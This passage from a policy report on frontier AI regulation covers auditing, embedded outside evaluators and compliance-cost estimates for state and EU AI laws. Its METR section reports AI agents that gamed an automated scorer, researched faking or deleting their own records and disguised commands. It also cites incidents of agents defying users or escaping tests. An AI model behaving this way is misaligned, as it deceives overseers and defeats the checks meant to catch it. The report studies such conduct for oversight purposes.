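Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days or weeks. An annual audit like the one in Illinois suits slow-moving matters, such as who may approve a release, much better than it suits a company's models, since a model audited in March may be obsolete by September. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with reviews after major releases or incidents, and with automated monitoring in between.

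Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. The paper's scale is still useful, partly because it shows how limited current reviews are.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Fortune (2026), the 91-page analysis came out the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

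OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back after they raised questions about how it had put together the data. When they pointed out in a second report that the transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI invited them a third time and gave them a fuller set. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, from which they learned much more than they could have from the first batch.

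The researchers used this material to revise the early explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the test answers, as first thought. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that faults in the test had made impossible. They soon worked out how to generate the codes that counted as answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the codes.

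The agents also researched how to fake or delete their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents successfully disguised some of their commands, but only on a small scale. This evidence became public more than two weeks after California officials said the breach didn't need reporting.

The investigation couldn't establish whether OpenAI had responded well or whether the same thing could happen again. It didn't cover OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned repairs, earlier incidents in training, or a later compromise of the company's infrastructure. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and suggest improvements. The public is therefore relying on OpenAI and advisers it chose for the information that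 would matter most to a regulator.

The evidence also had gaps. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

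The researchers took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They write that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. The same pressure probably applies to anyone who needs a company's invitation to investigate it.

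The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. METR now wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, investigators can describe in detail what a model did but have trouble explaining what in its training caused this.

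### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue for a particular level of risk from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that in the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents but said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

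In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

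The reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement. Good safeguards may also keep a more capable successor safe. But if models are safe because they aren't yet capable enough to be dangerous, each new model weakens the argument, and METR's conclusion about July is little evidence about the models of the following spring.

METR called the review "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but not whether the underlying facts were true. The review is probably AAL-1 at best on the scale of Brundage and colleagues. Even so, the internal version included examples, left out of the public report, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

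Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review. It did neither, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions before publication. That speaks well of Anthropic in this case, but it doesn't show that such a veto is harmless, because the public might never hear about a review that a company blocked.

### The objections

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents the objection that the state's law "describes a profession that does not exist". The same few people do appear repeatedly. METR worked on OpenAI's incident and Anthropic's reports, and earlier in the year it had examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

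A law that covers so few companies doesn't require an impossibly large number of auditors. METR has put six employees inside Anthropic. If each of the five to eight companies that Brookings expects California's law to cover needed a team that size, they would need 30 to 48 auditors in total. Recruiting them is difficult because they must understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation scheme and joint teams, so that a firm with experience of corporate controls could work with specialists in biology or hacking. They also warn against growing so fast that quality suffers, which is a danger when a legal deadline creates the demand.

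Independence is hard to secure for the same reason. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he would soon join METR. A former employee knows where a company's weak points are likely to be, but may also have to judge his friends' work. Illinois's financial-interest rule doesn't directly address friendships or past jobs, although the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction.

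An audit firm that depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this by refusing payment, but it still depends on the developer for access, and its account of the OpenAI investigation suggests that this has some of the same effect. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its AI law, so it could in principle collect auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Developers would then no longer choose their auditors or control their pay.

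Critics also worry that audits will check documents instead of safety. That worry is fair in Illinois, where auditors mainly judge a developer against its own framework, so a company with vague promises could pass easily. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", and want auditors to choose their own measures and compare companies with industry best practice as well as with company policies. But even a narrow audit would probably catch a developer that promised outside red-teaming and didn't do it.

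### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access whatever its competitors did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. California's AB 1 also proposes evaluators inside companies.

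In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. They also received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company, and that Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

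METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research give an early idea of what deeper access can achieve. The risk is that AI systems could speed up research, including the development of more powerful AI, faster than anyone can manage the dangers. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. For the August report, METR saw extensive non-public data and a private version of the text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different models, so access alone may not explain the change in tone. Still, METR could now give its own view of the risk as well as criticise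 Anthropic's argument.

Readers have to take much of that view on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. Anthropic's reason is plausible, particularly if the danger is AI progress that is already too fast. But the redactions prevent other experts from checking METR's reasoning, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with the right to see the unredacted version could provide a second opinion.

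Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. As evidence that METR lacks independence, Gyges cites its own disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

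Outside evaluators' lack of formal authority seems the most serious problem. They can find problems without it, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic. But Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors after an unwelcome report. A law could prevent that by making access compulsory and requiring a regulator's consent before a company dismissed its evaluators. It could also require evaluators to report serious findings directly to the regulator, so that someone with the power to stop a release would hear about a danger before the public did.

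## How compliance costs are estimated

Testing, risk assessments, incident reports and audits all take up people's working time, so most published estimates of compliance cost begin by counting hours. The standard formula is:

**cost = number of firms × (hours per firm × hourly wage + outside services)**

Outside services are those the firm buys, such as audits. Analysts usually apply the formula once to the first year and once to later years, because a firm spends much more when it sets up its procedures than when it mostly repeats them. Many of the numbers in the formula are guesses.

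### A worked example: California's privacy risk assessments

One of the fullest public calculations of compliance costs is California's estimate for a privacy rule. The rule requires companies that handle personal information in risky ways, such as by selling it, to assess the risks to consumers. It applies to thousands of ordinary businesses and has little to do with frontier models, but it makes risk assessment compulsory.

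In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, written for the California Privacy Protection Agency, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated what the rule would cost firms. After talking to people in industry, they estimated that each firm would need 120 hours to comply. They couldn't tell how firms would divide those hours among clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, so they took a simple average of the three hourly wages ($25.91, $42.67 and $100.61), which is about $56.40. At that wage, 120 hours cost $6,768 per firm.

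They didn't know how many firms the rule would affect either. They tried 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses subject to the state's privacy law, which gave first-year totals of $89 million, $177 million and $354 million. They used the average, $207 million, and assumed each later year would cost 15% to 30% of that, or $31 million to $62 million.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, objects that many small businesses would have to hire a consultant. He found a going rate of $148 an hour on a website that collects contract rates. At that rate, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760 per firm, 2.6 times the official figure.

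The 120 hours also cover only organising and record-keeping. Behnke and colleagues write that a complete assessment typically takes months and involves several employees, but they left out the rest of the work because they thought existing law already required firms to consider most of the same risks and benefits. They added nothing for firms that need several assessments, reasoning that the first accounts for most of the cost. CalChamber (2025), a business lobby, urged the agency to revise the draft rules and raised concerns about the cost assessment.

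### Rinehart's ten-year totals

Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, and he has argued against several state AI bills. He set out to estimate the cost of California's rule over ten years in today's money. Economists do this by discounting later costs, since a firm can cover a $100 bill due next year by setting aside slightly less than $100 now.

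According to the official figures, the risk assessments cost $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine. The ten-year total is $486 million to $765 million, or roughly $460 million to $710 million after discounting at 2% a year. Rinehart used the same figures and discount rate but gives a total of $4 billion to $7 billion.

The state's original assessment does not explain the difference. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimates that the whole package of rules, of which risk assessments were a small part, would cost an average of $1 billion a year for ten years. Rinehart's totals for just two parts of that package, risk assessments and automated decision-making, range from $22 billion to $35 billion.

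Rinehart seems to have entered the ten-year total as the cost of each year, then discounted and added the ten entries. At a 2% discount rate, this multiplies the total by 9.16. For the risk assessments, $486 million becomes $4.4 billion and $765 million becomes $7.0 billion, which match his figures. This is an inference from his published numbers, but the same mistake also reproduces his other totals.

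| Ten-year cost at a 2% discount rate | Rinehart's total | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessments, official figures** | $4.4–7.0 billion | $0.46–0.71 billion |
| **Risk assessments, all 52,326 firms** | $7.6–12.0 billion | $0.79–1.22 billion |
| **Risk assessments, all firms, consultants at $148 an hour (highest case)** | $32 billion | $3.2 billion |
| **Automated decision-making rules, official figures** | $18–28.3 billion | $1.9–2.9 billion |

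The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) later gave the state's own ten-year cost estimate for the risk assessments, $621 million. By then the agency had cut the estimated hours by 10% and the number of firms by 2%, far too little to explain a tenfold gap.

Rinehart's criticism of the official method still holds after the correction. The average of three guesses about how many firms must comply isn't a best guess, and he is right that readers should also see the cost if every firm must comply. At the official wage, that cost would be about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion.

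### Asking chatbots

Rinehart also thinks official estimates are often too low. In March 2025 he tried another method, asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the hours of work. For the privacy risk assessments, the official estimate is 120 hours in the first year and 18 to 36 in each later year. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours in the first year and 150 to 240 in each later year, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250 and then 40 to 150.

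His conclusion that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" holds much better for later years than for the first. ChatGPT's first-year range for the risk assessments includes the official figure, and its first-year range for the automated decision-making rules is mostly below the official figure.

The higher numbers may not mean the state was wrong, because Behnke and colleagues counted only the work that the new rule added, while an estimate from a chatbot playing a compliance officer may well cover all the compliance work. Rinehart's totals exaggerate the gap further. Using Claude's and Grok's estimates of the hours, he puts the cost at $47.3 billion to $74.1 billion, which again is consistent with the repeated counting. Without it, the range is about $4.8 billion to $7.5 billion, roughly six times the official cost for the same number of firms.

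Chatbots can help find tasks that an official estimate has left out. A chatbot can list the documents, training and reviews that each clause of a long bill seems to require, and a human analyst can check the list. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a Claude answer that a user posted online, allots 400 to 600 hours to writing a company's safety protocols. That figure isn't based on timesheets, though an analyst could ask a real developer whether it is plausible. Estimates from several chatbots wouldn't be independent of each other, because the chatbots learned from much the same public documents.

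Disagreement among chatbots' cost estimates is hard to interpret. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used four chatbots to price a bill on automated decisions. Their estimates of the ten-year cost per company ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. Rinehart took this range as a sign of how uncertain the bill's meaning was, but it could equally show that the chatbots couldn't estimate the cost reliably. The top figure probably contains an arithmetical error, because the highest first-year cost was $132,000, and even ten years at that price would total only $1.32 million.

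Rinehart calls his estimates "heroic" and says they can't be definitive. A fair test would be to ask chatbots to estimate the hours needed to comply with an older rule, then compare their answers with the hours companies recorded. Current models might do better than those of early 2025, but they would need to be tested the same way.

### The 2024 federal reporting rule

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to the federal government every quarter, and included an official estimate of their compliance costs. The proposal grew out of President Biden's since-revoked executive order, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

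The bureau expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total. According to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, the bureau thought the rule would affect no more than 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced". If it affected 15, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year. The bureau didn't convert the hours into money, but at $148 an hour they would cost each company about $49,000 a year. That covers reports to the government, not the testing behind them.

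Three industry groups, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the bureau that the estimate of 5,000 hours was much too low. Their members would have had to do the reporting, so they knew the work well but had a reason to overstate its cost.

Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. She may have reached such a high figure by taking the 5,000 hours as the burden on each company. Dividing her figures by 5,000 gives $114 and $163 an hour, which are ordinary professional rates, whereas dividing them by 333 gives more than $1,700 an hour.

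Official paperwork estimates have a poor record, though the errors go both ways. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of them. Rinehart reports that agencies never converted the hours into dollars in 76 of these estimates. One agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million, while another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours. The auditors found that agencies often relied on staff's personal judgement and had little way to check an estimate once the paperwork was in use. This record is a good reason to distrust the bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours, but it doesn't show that the true number was higher.

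### The Future Society's estimate per model

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers the cost of testing as well as paperwork. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for advanced models, published the memo in December 2023, while European negotiators were still debating the AI Act. It estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft, known as Article 28b, which it considered the most demanding version under negotiation. The final Act and the Code of Practice came later and contain different duties.

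The memo assumes that a developer would add five full-time staff to its existing red-teamers for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations. Three of the added staff would earn €200,000 a year and two would earn €424,906, a salary taken from an Anthropic job advertisement. A model trained with 10^26 operations would take the team a little over five months.

In the memo's estimate, outside experts cost $3,000 a day and work ten days a month, for one month on the smaller model and three on the larger. The estimate also includes the cost of repeat evaluations, assuming that 10% of the smaller models and 90% of the larger ones would fail the first time. Documentation and quality management cost the same for both, based on figures from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment.

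| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal evaluation** | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| **External evaluation** | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| **Documentation and quality management** | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Total compliance cost** | about €0.8 million | about €1.4 million |
| **Investment in the model** | €61 million | €2 billion |
| **Compliance as a share of investment** | 1.34% | 0.07% |

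The estimated cost of compliance is 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model. The share is lowest for the largest models, mainly because the investment rises 33-fold between the two columns, while the compliance cost rises by about 70%.

The investment figure is also high because it includes the full purchase price of chips and other hardware that a developer can reuse for later models. If a developer charged only a quarter of the hardware to the larger model, compliance would come to about 0.26% of the investment, which is still too small to support the argument that these duties would be ruinous. The staffing assumptions matter more, because a company that needed 50 extra people instead of five would spend about €6.4 million on internal evaluation alone.

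### Percentages for high-risk systems

Much higher percentages appear in debates about the AI Act. The EU estimates compliance costs for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, at 6–10% of the system's cost. The upper limit usually quoted is 17%, which *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) credits to a 2021 analysis by Laurer and colleagues. That figure best fits a company that starts with none of the required procedures.

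Papers that cite the 17% estimate tend to leave out its qualifications. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* applies it to "an AI system", without specifying a high-risk one, and treats it as a share of the system's total expense. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes it as an overhead on development costs, which is a smaller amount because a 17% overhead is only 14.5% of the new total. Both papers also cite costs of up to €400,000 for some systems. High figures support both papers' arguments, since the first argues for automating compliance and the second explains why companies look for ways around the law.

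The percentages come from a different kind of product and don't transfer to frontier models, because the cost of a quality management system doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of a model's chips. For The Future Society's €2 billion model, 17% would be about €340 million, roughly 240 times the organisation's own estimate.

### Estimates for the new state laws

California's official analysis of SB 53 covers what the law costs the state. In August 2025 the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterward on eight staff and outside consultants, who would set up the reporting system, review incidents, investigate and enforce the law. The committee also listed $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster, a part of the bill unrelated to safety duties.

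Those figures are for an earlier version of the bill, which included audits and sent incident reports to the Attorney General. Amendments in September redirected the reports to the Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, 2025). Some of the $2 million therefore probably moved to that office, and some was eliminated along with the audits.

In New York and Illinois, large frontier developers pay a share of the law's running costs, which taxpayers cover in California. A fiscal analysis in those two states therefore also helps predict part of a developer's bill.

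Rinehart again used chatbots to estimate how many hours developers themselves would spend complying with New York's RAISE Act. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), an opinion piece against the act, reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $148 an hour, the first year would cost between $158,000 and $416,000.

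He estimated the cost of the bill as it stood in June 2025, when it required regular third-party audits. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the amended law, which has no audit requirement. The audits probably make his estimate too high, but the chatbots may have missed other work. The estimate also can't include the disclosure statements and fees that the amendments added.

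None of these figures covers the cost of the Illinois audit. The closest official comparison is the yearly cybersecurity audit under California's privacy rules. Behnke and colleagues estimated that this audit would take 1,250 hours at $290 an hour, or $362,500, for a company with more than $1 billion in revenue. The first Illinois audits may well cost more, since frontier AI auditors have fewer established standards to work from.

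### Why the estimates differ

The choice of baseline, meaning what firms would have done without the law, can change an estimate considerably. For example, between the first draft and the final version of its privacy rules, California's privacy agency cut its estimate of their ten-year cost from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Part of the reduction came from lighter duties and part from a new assumption about cybersecurity audits, which make up 71% of the remaining cost.

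Behnke and colleagues had estimated that the first audit would cost $56,250 for a firm with less than $100 million in revenue, and 30% less if the firm already used a recognised security framework. They thought one in ten firms did. The agency first cut the hours by 25% because the final rule required less work. It then applied the 30% reduction to every firm, reasoning that existing law required reasonable security and that all firms should therefore be using a framework. These two steps lowered the estimate to about $29,500. The second step saves nothing for a firm without a framework, because it only shifts cost from the new rule to an existing law that the firm was not following.

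The California Privacy Protection Agency seems not to have updated every figure in its revised paperwork. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists the adopted rule at $4.8 billion and an alternative, apparently the less strict one, at $7.8 billion. A looser rule is unlikely to cost more, so the agency most likely estimated the alternative's cost using the old assumptions.

The baseline matters even more for frontier developers, since they were already doing much of what the laws require. Only the spending a law adds counts as a compliance cost, but that amount can grow even if the company's total spending stays the same. If competition would have led a company to halve its red-teaming budget next year, a law that prevents the cut has a compliance cost equal to half the current budget.

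Overlap between laws raises the same problem. Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses the overlap between the RAISE Act and SB 53. If each of the three state laws took 1,500 hours to comply with on its own, and 80% of that work counted for all three, a company subject to all of them would spend 2,100 hours. Adding up three separate estimates would give 4,500.

The number of firms covered can change the total cost just as much. California's first estimate for its automated decision-making rules was $835 million in the first year. The agency then limited the rules to systems that replace human judgement in significant decisions, which it thought would affect 10% of businesses, and the estimate fell to $448 million over ten years. The frontier laws cover so few companies that the total is modest even when each one's cost is high, so the cost per company is more informative.

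Hourly rates vary widely too. The privacy assessment uses a blended wage of $56.40, while The Future Society puts outside experts at $3,000 for an eight-hour day, or $375 an hour. The higher rate is probably closer to what a frontier developer would pay for specialist testing, though the lower one may be reasonable for filing a form. Estimates of the hours needed will also go out of date quickly, because models can now draft much of the paperwork, while more capable models give testers more to examine.

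Few of these estimates count the cost of delay. When the developer of Heron, the imaginary model, had to repair a weak filter before release, the standard formula would have counted the engineers' hours but not the sales lost while customers waited. Behnke and colleagues also left out lost revenue. The rule they studied could have stopped some firms from using personal data, but they thought other laws already banned those uses. They did model wider effects on the economy, and estimated that the package, with a first-year cost of $3.5 billion, would reduce the state's output by $27 billion before later gains from reduced cybercrime.

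Delaying the release of a frontier model could easily cost more than all other compliance work combined. If a developer's cost of capital is 5% a year, leaving a €2 billion investment idle for one week costs about €1.9 million, more than The Future Society's total estimate for complying with the draft Act. The true loss might be much smaller, because the developer can use its chips for other work while testers examine the model. It might also be much larger if a rival releases a similar model first. The delay counts as a compliance cost only if the developer would have released the model sooner without the law.

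## Which developers bear the cost

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". For a company that already follows them, state laws like SB 53 add little testing. They mainly add the work of turning internal documents into public ones that a prosecutor might read, along with filings, fees and, from 2028, the Illinois audit. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit. Its view carries some weight because a law firm has more to gain from making compliance sound hard.

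The laws add more work for companies that were doing less of it before. In its May 2026 filing to sell shares, SpaceX told investors that its xAI unit faced regulatory risk from the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October, devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to business risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In passages quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), the company warns that the rules it advocates "could increase our compliance burdens", affect when it releases models and slow its growth. It also warns that regulators could use its disclosures to justify stricter requirements for it than for "less transparent competitors". That would be a cost of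 openness that the standard formula of hours and wages leaves out. But lawyers put every plausible risk in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over one that a company omitted, so these warnings are weak evidence of how large the costs are.

New paperwork can also take people away from safety work. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission on a draft of the EU Code of Practice, argued that assessments every six months would divert safety engineers into "redundant documentation", and objected to committing a fixed percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment. The final Code requires only "adequate" budgets and a yearly check of the framework, though signatories must still report every six months on their most capable models. The concern is most convincing for small teams. If each of a firm's five safety specialists spent one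 month a year on documents, the firm would lose about 8% of the time they could spend on testing.

### Two hypothetical budgets

The budgets below are invented to show how costs change with a developer's size. One developer has $510 million in annual revenue, just above the revenue threshold in the state laws, and the other has $20 billion. Both train models using more than 10^26 operations, operate in all three states and have signed the EU Code. The budgets are for 2028, when the Illinois audit begins.

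| | Assumption | $510 million developer | $20 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permanent staff** | $400,000 a year each, including overheads; 5 people or 20 | $2.0 million | $8.0 million |
| **Testing** | $3 million per major model; one model a year or four | $3.0 million | $12.0 million |
| **Outside audit** | $400 an hour; 2,000 hours or 5,000 | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |
| **Legal work** | $800 an hour; 1,500 hours or 3,000 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
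| **Regulator fees** | Two state offices costing $2 million a year each, split equally among eight developers | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| **Total** | | **$7.5 million** | **$24.9 million** |
| **Share of revenue** | | **1.47%** | **0.12%** |

The testing figure assumes that the developer's own specialists and outside evaluators each spend 400 person-days on a model, at $3,000 a day, and use $600,000 of computing. The permanent staff write the frameworks and reports, monitor for incidents and handle them.

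The larger developer spends more than three times as much on compliance as the smaller one but has 39 times the revenue, so the smaller developer spends a share of its revenue that is about 12 times as large. A framework takes roughly as long to write for one model as for four, and a state filing costs about the same for any company.

These totals include work that the developers would have done without any law. Suppose the larger one would have done 80% of the staff work and testing anyway, and the smaller one 40%. If the law accounts for everything else in the table, it adds $8.9 million for the larger developer (0.04% of revenue) and $5.5 million for the smaller one (1.08%). As a share of revenue, the smaller developer's added cost is about 24 times the larger one's, double the ratio for the totals. Even if the smaller developer would also have done 80% of that work anyway, the law would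 add $3.5 million, or 0.69% of its revenue.

The testing cost is the least certain figure. If it were ten times as high, the total would be 6.8% of revenue for the smaller developer and 0.66% for the larger. That would hurt a small developer that is already losing money, as young AI companies often do, and its investors would have to cover the bill. The larger developer's total would still be modest, and the leading companies now have annual revenue well past $20 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

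### Crossing a line

The state laws exempt startups from most of these requirements. A frontier developer with $490 million in revenue doesn't need a framework, an Illinois audit or a disclosure statement, and pays no regulator fees. Anthropic argued for limiting transparency rules to the largest developers, to avoid burdening startups whose models pose little risk of catastrophe. The AI Act has no such exemption, so a company that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe needs most of the testing and staff in the table whatever its revenue. For that company, passing $500 million adds at most $2.5 million for the audit, fees and legal work. A company that operates only in the United States could face nearly all the costs in the table at once when it passes $500 million.

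The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. If a developer earns $480 million in 2028 and $520 million in 2029, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2030. If it operates a frontier model in New York or Illinois, it needs a disclosure statement on file that day or it risks a penalty of $1,000 a day in each state. It then has 90 days to hire an auditor for Illinois. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first, and advises companies approaching the thresholds to start preparing well in advance.

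A company can also cross the revenue threshold without growing, because its affiliates' revenue counts. A laboratory with $30 million in sales would take on the heavier duties if a conglomerate bought it, but the parent would have lawyers and money to help it comply. Compliance costs could therefore give a mid-sized developer one more reason to sell itself to a larger company, although a few million dollars a year seems unlikely to determine whether it sells.

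Developers have more control over how much computing power they use than over revenue. A company could stay outside the state laws by stopping training just short of 10^26 operations. Splitting the work into two stages wouldn't keep it under the threshold, because the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company competing to have the best model would probably lose far more from the weaker performance of a smaller training run than it would save on compliance.

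Critics say computing power is a poor measure of danger. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress has warned that a test based on computing costs could catch harmless systems and miss smaller, dangerous ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* (2025). Both errors are likely. A very large model for translating novels might never help anyone attack a power grid, while a small one trained for hacking might. The test will miss more dangerous models as training methods improve, because developers will need less computing power to reach the same ability.

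Computing power has the practical advantage that a developer can predict it before training begins. Nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities until the model exists, and a company that has to run expensive tests to learn whether a law applies has already paid much of the cost of complying. A sensible compromise is to use computing power to decide which developers must test for dangerous abilities, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. The laws already largely do this for models above the computing threshold. They do little about dangerous models below it, though the AI Act lets regulators designate some of them.

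Revenue is an even worse measure of risk, because a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model safer. The revenue test mainly identifies companies that can afford to carry out the duties.

### Open models and companies that build on others' work

Most businesses that use AI have no direct duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that in New York, a company is not a frontier developer if it only licenses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model. Such a company may still pay indirectly through higher prices. If the two developers in the table passed on their full costs, a customer spending $1 million a year on models would pay about $1,200 more to the larger developer or $14,700 more to the smaller one. The smaller developer would struggle to charge that while its rival raised prices by only 0.12%, so its owners would probably absorb most of the cost.

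Customers may care more about access than price. If a developer holds back a model or offers its unfiltered version only to approved firms, a small security company could wait months for a tool that its larger competitors already have.

The rules are less clear for a company that retrains someone else's model. The Illinois bill counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a software company with $600 million in revenue downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adapts it using a tiny fraction of that computing power. The bill could mean that the company has trained a model above the threshold and needs a framework and an audit, or that only the computing power it used itself counts. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of a law aimed at the few companies that create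 these models, but a cautious company would want regulators to confirm it.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have the same duties as other frontier developers. The Illinois definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification. Open release makes some duties harder to meet. After an incident, a developer that serves its model through its own website can add a filter or cut off access, but it can't do this for copies that users have downloaded. Under the EU Code, an open-weight developer would therefore need to show that the risk is acceptable even after users remove the safeguards. That takes more testing, and a sufficiently capable model might not pass.

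Even keeping records is harder for developers of open models. How long an Illinois developer must keep its audit report depends on when it stops deploying the model, which isn't clear for an open model because copies may circulate for decades. Storing the report is cheap, but the same uncertainty affects how long the developer must monitor the model for incidents, and monitoring isn't cheap.

### Three state laws and a federal draft

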